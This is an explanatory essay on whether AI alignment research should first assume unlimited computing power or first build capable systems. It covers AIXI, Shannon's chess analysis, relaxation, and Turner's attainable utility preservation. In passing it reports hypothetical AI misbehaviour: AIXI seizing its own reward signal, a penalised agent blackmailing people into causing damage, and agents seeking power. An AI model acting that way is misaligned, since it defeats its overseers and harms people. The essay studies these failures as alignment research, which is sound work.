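# Simplified versions of the friendly AI problem: whether to solve AGI first, or alignment with unlimited computing power first

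## What are the full problem and its simplified versions?

The friendly AI problem is to design a machine that thinks as broadly as a person does, reliably acts in human interests, and runs on hardware that somebody could build. The term "friendly AI" was common until about 2015; most researchers now say "aligned AI" and "the alignment problem." No one knows how to meet all three requirements together, so researchers often set one aside and study the rest. They have long disagreed about which one to set aside first.

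The full problem has three requirements, the broadest of which is general intelligence. Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that could perform all the intellectual tasks a human can, though many writers require only most of them. A spam filter does not meet this requirement, even if it is harmless.

The word "friendly" in the problem's name refers to alignment. Gooen and Shovelain call a machine friendly if humans would favour its values. This definition leaves open whose values count, whether one person's wishes are even consistent, and what people would want if they thought for longer. To sort designs into kinds, it is enough to define an aligned machine roughly as one that reliably acts in people's interests, including in situations its designers did not foresee.

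Feasibility means that the program can do its work in a useful amount of time on a computer that people could build. Some of the best-known theoretical designs in the field fall so far short of this that no engineering could make them feasible.

Hold general intelligence fixed, and the other two requirements give four cases.

| | Runs on a computer that could be built | Needs unlimited computing power |
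|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Friendly AI: the full problem | An aligned AI that exists only on paper |
| Not aligned | Capable but unaligned AI | An unaligned AGI that exists only on paper |

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an agent that maximises reward using unlimited computing power, belongs in the lower right-hand cell because nothing in the definition ties the reward to human interests. The lower row also includes machines that might be aligned but that nobody can vouch for, since a developer who cannot tell whether a machine is aligned has not solved the problem.

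Let G be the set of programs that would be generally intelligent on a large enough computer, A the set of aligned programs, and F the set of programs that work on a computer somebody could build. The full problem is to find a member of G ∩ A ∩ F. Without the alignment requirement, any member of G ∩ F is a solution, and without the feasibility requirement, any member of G ∩ A is. A friendly AI would belong to both of these larger sets, so neither simplified problem can be harder than the full one. (Dropping feasibility permits unlimited computing power but does not require its use.) It follows that people who cannot describe an aligned AI even for an unlimited computer have no friendly AI either. Solving both simplified problems does not necessarily solve the full one, because the solutions may be two different programs, and somebody would still have to work out how to combine them into one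 with all three properties.

### Two routes to the same cell

Choosing which simplified version to solve first means choosing a path through this table. Both paths can start from AIXI, in the lower right, and both aim for the upper left.

Capability first moves left along the bottom row and then up. Developers build a capable AI on real computers, and then they or others work out how to align it. Unbounded alignment first moves up and then left. Theorists work out an aligned AI for an unlimited computer, and then someone finds a version that real machines can run. Nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so it cannot hurt anyone, but its author also can never learn from watching it fail. A capable, unaligned program on real hardware can do harm, but people can test it.

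No single planner chooses between the two paths, and different people can follow both at once. Gooen and Shovelain build their model on this fact, with research inside a venture devoted to friendly AI running alongside AGI research that the venture does not control. In practice, the order depends on which simplified version of the problem somebody solves first, whatever any one group would have preferred.

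In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute published a list of open problems that touched on this question. Some involved finding an ideal method of reasoning and then a computable approximation to it, which follows the unbounded-first order. Another was to determine which problems people must solve themselves and which they could hand to an AI, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants capability first. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2015 its researcher Nate Soares published *MIRI's Approach*, which defends solving problems in principle before solving them in practice. The same year, readers of Gooen and Shovelain's post argued in the comments over whether theorists could make progress on friendly AI by first solving it for an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power.

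Very capable AI came first. As of late 2026, companies run it on real computers, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it is aligned. No solution to alignment that assumes unlimited computing power has gained acceptance either.

### Relaxation, unbounded solutions and reduction

In mathematical optimisation, relaxation means dropping or weakening a constraint to make a hard problem easier, then using the easier problem's answer to learn something about the hard one. Suppose a firm must move 23 pallets in vans that hold five each. If the firm could hire fractions of a van, it would need 4.6 vans. It can only hire whole vans, but the 4.6 figure still shows that four are too few.

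Alignment researchers relax a problem in the hope of learning what the full solution would have to do, and seldom get a number from it. Alex Turner, in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020), advises researchers to remove constraints until they can make some progress on the problem, but to keep enough of the difficulty that it is still a little confusing. His example is from 2018, when he wanted to measure an AI's impact on the world so that a designer could penalise harmful side effects. He first assumed infinite computing power and was as confused as before. He then added a perfect model of the world, and after adding a complete formula for human preferences, he quickly concluded that harmful impact is a fall in how far human values can still be satisfied. Since nobody has the formula, he dropped that assumption and proposed penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals of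 every kind.

Turner admits that he tidied up the story and that the resulting measure has loopholes. Still, lack of computing power turned out not to be his obstacle, which shows that a researcher who relaxes the wrong constraint stays stuck. Turner adds that the tactic works badly on questions that are not well posed, such as free will.

An unbounded solution is a fully specified program that would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited. A bounded solution solves the problem on a computer that people could build. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an unbounded solution for chess, which searches every legal continuation to the end of the game and picks a move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion on a real machine. Deep Blue did not play perfectly, so even in chess the practical program solved an easier problem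 than Shannon's ideal program would.

"Fully specified" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. If a chess program ranks moves by calling a function named "goodness of the move", and nobody has written that function, no computer, however powerful, can run the program. Using a Greek letter for the function may make the program look formal, but it doesn't specify how to compute goodness. Likewise, a design for an aligned AI is not fully specified if it contains a term for "what humans really value" but no procedure for computing it.

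Soares uses this distinction to sort the open problems of AI into two groups. In the first group, researchers know a brute-force method but not a practical one. In 2015 he put computer vision and conversation here, provided that a tamper-proof device scores the program's answers. In the second group, nobody knows how to get an answer even by brute force, and MIRI chose to work on these problems. Soares also weakens the alignment requirement by asking what would remain unsolved given lots of computing power and a very simple goal instead of the whole of human values. This further simplifies the problem in the upper right-hand cell.

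Reduction is a separate idea from relaxation, though the two often appear together. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing how to turn a solution to B into a solution to A. For example, multiplying whole numbers reduces to adding them, because anyone who can add can also multiply, if slowly. Soares presents his question about easier problems as a rewording of whether researchers can reduce building a beneficial AI to some simpler task. The two questions are close but differ in an important way. Dropping a constraint always yields a problem that is no harder, but unlike a reduction, it doesn't guarantee that a solution to the new problem can be turned into a solution to the original.

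Researchers have proposed simpler tasks other than alignment with unlimited computing power. Soares mentions that some would reduce aligned AI to reliably predicting human behaviour. In the debate under the post by Gooen and Shovelain, a commenter called jessicat proposed reducing it to AGI itself. Theorists would look for an aligned design that works on a hypercomputer, then try to restate its impossible parts as jobs that a sufficiently capable AI could do, such as learning from reward. If they succeeded, every advance capability researchers made in AGI would also bring the aligned design closer to running. The commenter did not claim that anyone had found such a reduction, but thought it could not be ruled out because so few people had looked.

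### What "unlimited computing power" can mean

Writers who assume unlimited computing power may mean either of two very different machines, and they often add a further assumption unrelated to computing power.

The milder machine is finite but absurdly large. In *Unphysically large finite computer* (2016), Yudkowsky guesses that a clever civilisation might get a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) computations out of our universe. To perform a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros), it would have to outlast the decay of protons and get round the second law of thermodynamics. Nobody will ever build such a machine, but any calculation assigned to it ends after a finite number of steps. It could play perfect chess, because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which keeps games finite. It could also run AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that limits the length and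 running time of the programs it considers.

Yudkowsky's *Hypercomputer* (2016) defines a hypercomputer as an imaginary device that can answer precise questions that no finite computer, however large, can settle. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. An ordinary computer can run the program and will find out if it stops. But a program still running after a googol steps might stop on the next one or never, and no general method can tell which. nLab, an online reference work on mathematics, illustrates hypercomputation with a machine that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such a machine could run every step and report whether the program ever stopped. Yudkowsky thinks it exceptionally unlikely that our universe contains a hypercomputer.

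AIXI in its original form needs a hypercomputer because it relies on the Solomonoff prior. This prior gives every computable explanation of the data a weight that halves with each extra bit of program length, and computing those weights exactly requires knowing which programs ever produce an output. When another commenter in the 2015 debate objected that anyone who reasons from a hypercomputer will mostly derive paradoxes, jessicat replied that theorists should use only ideal methods that a finite computer can approximate as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition, although no finite computer can tell in general how close its approximation is.

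It usually makes little difference which of the two machines a theorist imagines, because nobody can run the program on either. Yudkowsky does see a benefit in reducing a problem from an infinite machine to a finite one, since infinite cases have their own mathematical pitfalls, especially when agents reason about themselves or one another. Theorists sometimes choose a hypercomputer for convenience. For example, they may want one agent that can predict a second outright, while the second can only prove general facts about the first. They can describe this relation in a line or two by giving the agents impossible machines of unequal strength.

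The remaining assumption concerns the agent's situation, which may be unrealistic in several ways. The agent may know its environment perfectly, or be large enough to simulate all of it. The environment may stay unchanged while the agent decides on its next move. Often the agent is outside the world altogether, and only observations and actions pass between them. None of this requires a powerful computer. A student's program that steers a dot around a ten-by-ten grid has all of these features and runs on a laptop. AIXI combines unlimited computing power with some of them. It has to learn what its environment is like, but it takes turns with that environment and is outside it. Turner's perfect world model was also an assumption about the setting, and assumptions of this sort, rather than infinite computing power, let him start making progress.

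Unlike an agent behind a barrier, an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and the world can change or destroy it. Assuming unlimited computing power is separate from assuming a barrier. Even if an embedded agent's computing power could grow without limit, the agent couldn't hold a complete simulation of its surroundings, because they include the computer it runs on.

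## Why solve the problem in principle before solving it in practice?

Aligning an AI with unlimited computing power cannot be harder than building a friendly AI, but solving the simplified problem might still leave researchers unable to build one. Those who want to start with unlimited computing power therefore need a reason to expect their solution to be useful later. Most of their reasons come from the history of mathematics and computing, especially from chess.

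### What an easier problem can teach

A salesman has to visit four cities and return home. The cities lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 km long and 3 km wide. The trip around the edge is 14 km long, and the two trips that use both 5 km diagonals are 16 km and 18 km. These are the only possible round trips, so the salesman can easily check them all. With forty cities there are about 10⁴⁶ round trips, and the salesman needs some way to learn about the best one without checking every trip.

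The problem becomes easier if the roads only have to connect the cities, without forming a loop. The shortest network that does this, called a minimum spanning tree, consists of both short sides and one long side, 10 km in all. A computer can find this tree almost at once, even for forty cities. Removing one road from any round trip leaves a network that still connects every city, so no round trip can be shorter than 10 km, and a salesman with fuel for only 9 km doesn't need to search for one.

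The tree can also be used to build a round trip. Suppose it consists of the roads DA, AB and BC. A salesman who walks along the tree from D to C and back covers 20 km and passes through A and B twice. If he skips the repeat visits and goes straight from C to D, his round trip is 14 km, the shortest possible. The length depends on where he starts. If he starts from A and visits D first, the same method gives the trip A, D, B, C, A, which is 16 km. But a short cut over open ground never adds distance, so the method never gives a trip longer than 20 km here, or longer than twice the shortest trip on any map.

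That guarantee depends on a fact about distance, which the salesman had to know separately. If he were paying tolls instead of walking, the direct road from C to D might be very expensive. The tree would still give him a lower limit on the cost of a trip, but the recipe for turning it into a trip would come with no guarantee. For alignment, theorists can state the easier problem, but they have no general recipe for turning its solution into a machine that somebody could build, and no limit on how much they would lose in the conversion.

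If alignment were impossible even with unlimited computing power, it would be impossible in practice too. But the fact that nobody has solved the unlimited version yet doesn't rule out finding a practical solution first. Someone who found a practical aligned AI by working on it directly would also have solved the unlimited version, without ever having thought about it. The case for starting with the unlimited version therefore depends on a further claim, that people who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power are confused about what a solution has to do, and are unlikely to stumble on a practical one while they are confused.

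### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen built an automaton that appeared to play chess, a figure in Turkish dress sitting behind a box of machinery. Johann Maelzel later toured the United States with it, and Edgar Allan Poe watched it play in Richmond, Virginia. Poe's 1836 essay, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997), correctly concludes that a man was hiding in the box. Poe also worked out where the man could put his legs while Maelzel opened each door in turn.

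Poe also thought he could prove without looking inside the box that no machine could play chess. He argued that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could do arithmetic because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he reasoned, no move follows necessarily from another, and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any sequence of moves set in advance.

This was a shrewd remark for its time, because the branching of possible moves is what makes chess hard to compute. But a chess machine can play without predicting the next position if it has a rule that produces a move for any position. The opponent's choice is then just new data. Babbage seems to have seen no obstacle. According to the Library of America (2018), his 1864 autobiography reaffirmed his belief that game-playing machines would come, and he later sketched an automaton for tic-tac-toe.

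Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a machine because it sometimes lost. A true machine would always win, he wrote, because whoever discovered how to make a machine win one game could extend the same principle to all of them. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calls this a non sequitur. Poe overlooked the amount of calculation required, which is the whole difference between a perfect chess program and one that a real computer can run.

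Shannon starts from the theorem that, because chess has no chance or hidden information, in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. To find out which, a machine can list all its legal moves, then all the replies, and so on to the end of every possible game. It marks each ending as a win, a loss or a draw, then finds a perfect move by working backwards to the current position, choosing the best result for itself on its own turns and assuming the worst on its opponent's.

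Shannon then shows that nobody could use this method. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰ games. Shannon says that at a millionth of a second per game, choosing the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that a large modern machine might be 10⁸ times faster than the one Shannon imagined, which hardly helps. Shannon also considers a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

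For the practical program he keeps the backward reasoning and changes where it starts. The machine looks only a few moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a rough score:

score = White's points − Black's points

Shannon's formula gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A side loses half a point for every doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for every legal move it has. Shannon gives the king a value of 200 so that no other advantage can outweigh checkmate. He offers the formula only as an illustration, and says that the half and the tenth are his own rough estimates.

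A program that examines every line to a depth of three moves for each side still has about 10⁹ positions to score. At a microsecond each, that takes more than 16 minutes a move, and the program plays badly because it may stop to count pieces halfway through an exchange of queens. So Shannon proposes that the program continue each line until the position is quiet, and that it pursue only promising lines, such as checks and captures. He had reason to think this selection would help, because in an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master choosing a move considered just 44 positions.

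*Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* notes that no program played chess in 1950, and that a few years later Alan Turing called the play of the best algorithm of the day aimless. Reaching the world championship from there took faster machines and several new ideas. One was alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip lines that cannot affect its choice. In an example of Shannon's, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. White's first move guarantees White a score of at least +1. If the first reply the program checks to the second move leaves a score of −7, the program can reject that move without checking the other two replies, because the first move is already better.

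Pruning of this kind never changes the answer. If the program examines the best moves first, it can search three moves deep for each side by scoring about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million. Real programs have to guess which moves are best, so they save less. In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov using this type of search on custom chess chips. Shannon had wished for a special "chess organ" in place of the arithmetic unit but thought it would cost too much.

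The story supports the method in one respect. Shannon's perfect player defines what a practical program is trying to approximate, and programmers can use it to prove that alpha-beta pruning is safe. Poe had no such standard, and he could hardly have started on a practical program while he believed that chess was not a matter of calculation. Shannon could draw on the theory of computation, which Alonzo Church and Turing had worked out in the 1930s.

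In other ways, Shannon's chess example gives less support for spending years on the ideal case. He describes the perfect player in about a paragraph, then sketches a practical program in the same paper. The perfect player also ignores how easy a position is to win, which matters in real games. It treats a position in which White is a queen ahead and one in which White is barely winning simply as wins, but a fallible player will find the first far easier. Shannon wants his rough score to take many values for this reason.

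Not everyone needed the ideal solution first. Shannon mentions a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built by 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that ending, decades before anybody published a method for playing the whole game. But Shannon chose chess partly because its rules and goal are sharply defined, and alignment has no agreed equivalent of checkmate.

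### Soares's case for problems nobody can brute-force

In an essay for MIRI, Soares uses the lesson of chess to choose research problems. A researcher asks what nobody could solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had an enormous computer and a simple goal like making diamond. This produces too many problems to study, so Soares keeps only those that meet three conditions. Mathematicians must be able to make progress on the problem now. Ordinary AI research must be unlikely to solve it anyway. And people must need the answer before they can safely hand the remaining work to a machine, since it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable ones.

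Because of these filters, MIRI left deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to others. Soares saw it as an exciting tool for problems that researchers already knew how to solve by brute force. He thought most readers would accept the filters but doubt the question behind them, because they wouldn't see what puzzles about an imaginary computer had to do with the AI people eventually build.

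Part of his answer is that trial and error will not be safe enough for machines smarter than people. He describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits lacked the capacitors a human designer would use. Instead, its tracks acted as a radio aerial, and it amplified a signal picked up from a nearby computer. Testing the design in a simulation would have missed this fault, because the experimenters would have simulated only the features they thought relevant, and radio reception would not have been among them.

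This is a good argument for understanding a search process before relying on what it finds, but a weaker one for getting that understanding from the theory of an ideal case. The experimenters could examine a working circuit, which is the kind of learning that people who want to build first have in mind.

Soares's better example is probability theory. He grants that neural network researchers could have made a lot of progress without it. But they would have had no way to check, for instance, whether a learning program gives some possibility a prior probability of zero. Such a program can never learn that the possibility is real, because it updates by multiplying its prior by the strength of the evidence. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, which would update every probability exactly as the theory requires, but engineers use the theory to see where their approximations will fail. Soares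 thinks that comparable tools are missing for agents that model the world they live in. He also reports that the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which treats intelligence in this idealised way, as one of four signs that the time had come to work on AGI.

Defenders of the method also have a more practical reason. Trying to write a program is a good way to discover that an idea is vague, and often failing to outline the code on a whiteboard is enough to show it. Writing the rest of a working program only delays the discovery. Deep Blue's code, for example, would not have helped Poe without Shannon's paragraph.

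A full specification also makes arguments easier to settle. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had misread the design. Idealised agents may also be a better guide to very capable machines than to present ones. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern programs' play mostly looks like good chess.

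Around 2015, theorists also had no program capable enough to display the behaviour that worried them, such as reasoning about how to change its own code. This reason for starting with theory is much weaker now that researchers have far more capable systems to study.

### Which constraint to drop

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) gives a reason for ignoring computing power in particular. He argues that planning should start with whatever is scarce, because scarce things determine what a solution looks like. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't plan the route around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but someone driving an electric car would have to plan the whole trip around charging points.

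Wentworth argues that it makes sense to treat computing power and data as free because both are quickly getting cheaper. With unlimited amounts of both, researchers know roughly how to get the best possible predictions, by approximating Solomonoff's method, so good prediction can be taken for granted too. He adds that data scientists already work in this spirit. Most of their difficulty is in turning a client's problem into a prediction task, after which they can apply standard algorithms. On this view, researchers can find the hard parts of alignment by asking what would still go wrong with a perfect predictor. *Alignment as Translation* takes the idea to its limit, where computing power and information are free and software has a perfect model of the world down to the microscopic level. Somebody would still have to specify what the software should do with that model.

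*Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* distinguishes between slack and taut constraints. A constraint is slack if one can ignore it now and easily satisfy it later, and taut if ignoring it means starting again. Someone flying home for Christmas can leave the ride to the airport until the last few days, but needs to book the flight well in advance. The essay recommends starting with the taut constraints, except in unfamiliar territory, where nobody knows which constraints are taut and working on a simple piece of the problem may be the easiest way to find out.

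A lot depends, then, on whether limited computing power is a slack constraint in alignment, meaning one that adds little to the difficulty. In chess it was nearly the whole difficulty. Shannon needed only a paragraph to solve chess for a machine with unlimited computing power, but it took another 47 years for a real computer to beat the world champion in a match. His ideal solution helped clear up a confusion, but someone who wanted to start with the hardest part of chess would have started with the shortage of computing power. Wentworth's argument requires that the hardest part of alignment remain even with unlimited computing power.

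Nobody has an accepted solution to the friendly AI problem even for a computer with unlimited power, which supports solving the problem in principle first. Limited computing power can't be the only difficulty, although it may still be hard to deal with afterwards.

Commenting on Wentworth's post, Donald Hobson thought the main benefit of assuming infinite computing power was that it lets people solve one part of a problem without solving the rest. He added that brute-force methods are usually easier to find than efficient ones and are a good starting point for approximations. John Maxwell, another commenter, pointed out that some failures might appear only in the limit of infinite computing power, and might come from a quirk of one infinite algorithm that nobody intends to run. Wentworth agreed that trouble with one such algorithm doesn't make a problem hard. A solution may use infinite computing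 power but doesn't have to, so if a design avoids the trouble by not using it, the problem was easy. A problem is hard if nobody can solve it even when every method is allowed.

### How Turner reached attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner's work on side effects is the most detailed example of an alignment researcher using relaxation to develop a method that runs. Turner writes in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* that he had just convinced himself the problem had no clean solution. A designer might want an AI that doesn't cause damage, such as broken vases. If the AI is penalized for every broken vase, it will try to stop people from breaking their own. If it is penalized only for the vases that are its own fault, it has a reason to blackmail people into breaking them.

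After an hour at a whiteboard, he tried relaxing the problem. Assuming infinite computing power did not help, but assuming a complete formula for human preferences did. He then dropped the formula and proposed penalising any change in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. He called this attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the definition. Let R(s,a) be the reward that the designer has specified for taking action a in situation s, which may be wrong. Choose some auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N and a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. Write Qᵢ(s,a) for the total reward, discounted over time, that the agent could still collect under Rᵢ if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible. In a common version of AUP, the agent maximises

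R(s,a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,a₀)

The sum in the numerator measures how much the action changes what the agent could achieve, compared with the baseline. The sum in the denominator puts the change on a common scale and requires the auxiliary rewards to be positive. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for going straight through a vase and 0.9 for going round it, and has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it waits. Going round leaves both at 10, so there is no penalty. Breaking the vase leaves one at 10 and cuts the other to 4, so the penalty is 6/20, or 0.3, times λ. With λ = 1, breaking the vase is worth 0.7, so the robot goes round. With λ = 0.1, it is worth 0.97, so the robot breaks the vase. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which weakens any incentive the agent might have to manipulate or protect particular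 abilities.

Theory alone could not have shown whether the auxiliary goals had to resemble human ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that they need not. In gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares, agents behaved cautiously and still did their jobs even when the experimenters generated the auxiliary rewards at random. The thesis also describes a proof that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, converges for AUP. In tests across different settings and versions, AUP compared well with a rival method that tries to keep earlier situations reachable.

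This finding helps the researcher get from the easier problem back to a program that runs, so its role for AUP is roughly that of the fact about short cuts for the salesman. But it is much weaker, because it comes from experiments in small artificial worlds and puts no limit on what a more capable agent might do.

Turner at first thought AUP was probably wrong in some way he hadn't noticed. A few weeks later he thought it had a good chance of solving the impact problem, and took a photograph to mark the occasion. By 2020 he acknowledged that it had loopholes, but thought they were not obvious and should not have stopped him. He had also decided that side effects were a poor way to think about impact.

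Work on the idea has continued since that first optimism faded. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That guarantee is useful, but keeping such a rate low is a much narrower aim than alignment.

Turner used relaxation again in 2019, to study why agents with very different goals tend to seek the same resources. He set aside the general case, in which an agent might face any computable world, and proved results about worlds with only a few states and no chance events. Within half a year he had enough theory to explain much of the pattern. Neither of his successes depended on assuming unlimited computing power. They support simplifying a problem until one can make progress on it, but they provide little evidence about whether the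 limit on computing power is the right constraint to drop.

### Does history favour theory first?

Soares claims that people have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades before they need them. Church and Turing worked out what machines can compute before electronic computers existed. Kolmogorov gave probability theory secure foundations after centuries in which attempts to formalise uncertainty had led to paradoxes. Soares thought MIRI's questions, such as how an ideal agent would reason about unproved mathematical statements, were about as general as Kolmogorov's.

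Soares added another example in the comments. In the 1970s, engineers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written facts and rules. They could have concluded that the world is messy and no exact method will ever work. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and tied them to Bayesian inference. Soares said this made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete, and he expected more similar advances.

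The commenter Jacob Cannell replied that graphical models quickly replaced expert systems only in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Hand-written rules, he said, continued to dominate robotics, vision, speech recognition and most other fields for decades, until neural networks displaced them. He compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment, and hardly anyone tries to prove that one is better than another.

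Soares answered that he wasn't asking for exact solutions and would happily accept one full of statistics. He then imagined asking a programmer from the future, who knew how to build an AGI, how the machine came to model the world on several levels at once. He expected the programmer to explain this clearly, and asked whether Cannell thought the programmer would instead have no idea, having simply trained a big neural network for a long time.

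As far as capability goes, that is close to what happened. The companies that run today's most capable systems got them by training very large networks, and cannot give the explanation Soares hoped for. Cannell had been more optimistic, predicting that builders would understand the inner workings of their neural networks in some detail. The existence of these systems counts against the idea that people need a theory of world-modelling before they can build a machine that does it, but not against Soares's other claim, that building such machines without understanding them is dangerous.

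Steam power is another case in which practice came first. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of mines in 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot showed that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than an ideal frictionless one. Carnot's engine is the sort of idealisation that Soares admires, and later engineers learned a lot from it, but Newcomen and James Watt built their engines without it. Taken together, the examples make it hard to say whether theory or practice usually comes first.

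| Field | Working practice | Theory of the ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Carnot, 1824 |
| Probability | Pascal and Fermat divide the stakes of an unfinished game, 1654 | Kolmogorov's axioms, 1933 |
| Computing | First stored-program computer, 1948 | Church and Turing, 1936 |
| Chess | Deep Blue beats the champion, 1997 | Shannon, 1950 |
| Automated reasoning under uncertainty | Expert systems, 1970s | Pearl's graphical models, 1980s |
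| Deep learning | Networks win at image recognition, 2012 | Still incomplete |

Theory came before practice in computing and in chess, though in computing the lead was twelve years, less than "decades in advance." Kolmogorov, whom Soares regards as a particularly good parallel, formalized probability after gamblers, insurers and astronomers had been using it for more than two centuries. Pearl likewise had a generation of working programs to study when he saw what they lacked. Their work was very valuable, but both men were studying an existing practice, so anyone who wants to build AI first could cite them just as well.

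Soares's examples may also be a biased sample. They are all people whose foundations turned out to matter, which is why textbooks cover them. A fair count would include everyone who tried to lay foundations for a technology that did not exist yet, even those whose work led nowhere. Neither Soares nor Cannell, whose examples are successes of the opposite kind, attempts such a count. Even with a full list, someone would have to decide what counts as a failure. Church and Turing, for example, were working on David Hilbert's request for a mechanical method to decide whether any given statement of logic can be proved. They showed that no such method exists, and computer science grew partly out of that negative result.

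The cases on Cannell's side also have in common that mistakes were local and people survived to learn from them, which allowed practice to advance before theory. When steam boilers burst, they killed the people nearby, and engineers examined the wreckage and built better boilers. When an expert system gave a bad answer, someone corrected a rule. Soares doubts that people will be able to learn from mistakes in this way with a machine smarter than its designers. Cannell proposed to test for safety much earlier, on a population of childlike AIs, and to keep the safest designs as they grew more intelligent. His plan works only if good behaviour in the weaker machines is evidence about the stronger ones, and we can't learn whether it is from chess or steam engines.

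## How would one build an AGI with unlimited computing power?

Unlike chess, general intelligence has no rules that define winning. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter points out that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because those problems are hard even to define exactly. He offers AIXI as both a mathematical definition of the AI problem and a solution to it. He first set out the theory in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI is still the best-known solution to general intelligence that assumes unlimited computing power and leaves out alignment.

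### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can. For a robot, the action might be a set of motor commands, the observation a camera image, and the reward a score typed in by a person. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two computers joined by a pair of tapes, one carrying actions and the other carrying observations and rewards. Each computer also has a private tape for its own working.

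If the agent knew which program the environment was running, it could go through every possible way of behaving over a finite lifetime and pick the one that earns the most. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers every program the environment might be running. It discards the programs that would have produced something other than what it has seen so far, and weights the rest by the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action that AIXI takes in cycle t as

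argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) · W

where

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ

Here aₜ, oₜ and rₜ are the action, observation and reward in cycle t, and m is the number of further cycles the agent plans for. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) is what it prints when it runs program q with those actions as input. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. W adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen and then print one particular future. Each Σ in the first line sums over the possible next observations and rewards. Each max takes the highest value that any action can reach, and argmax gives the action that reaches it.

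Like Shannon's perfect player, AIXI works backwards from the end, but on the other side's turns it averages over what might happen, weighted by W, instead of assuming the worst.

Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 2⁻³ and 2⁻⁵, or 0.8 and 0.2 once rescaled to add up to 1. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is. Action B gives 0.5 if the shorter program is right and 1 if the longer one is. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for B, so AIXI takes A. If an observation then rules out the shorter program, the expected reward becomes 0 for A and 1 for B, so AIXI takes B.

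The same formula makes AIXI experiment when it has time to use what it learns. Suppose there is also an action C, which earns 0.85 under either program and so reveals nothing about which is right. With one cycle left, C is the best choice. With two left, taking C twice earns 1.7. But if AIXI starts with A, it learns from the reward which program is right and can earn 1 in the second cycle either way, for an expected total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. So AIXI tries A first.

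| Action | Reward under the 3-bit program (weight 0.8) | Reward under the 5-bit program (weight 0.2) | Value with one cycle left | Value as the first of two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.7 |

### What mathematicians have proved about it

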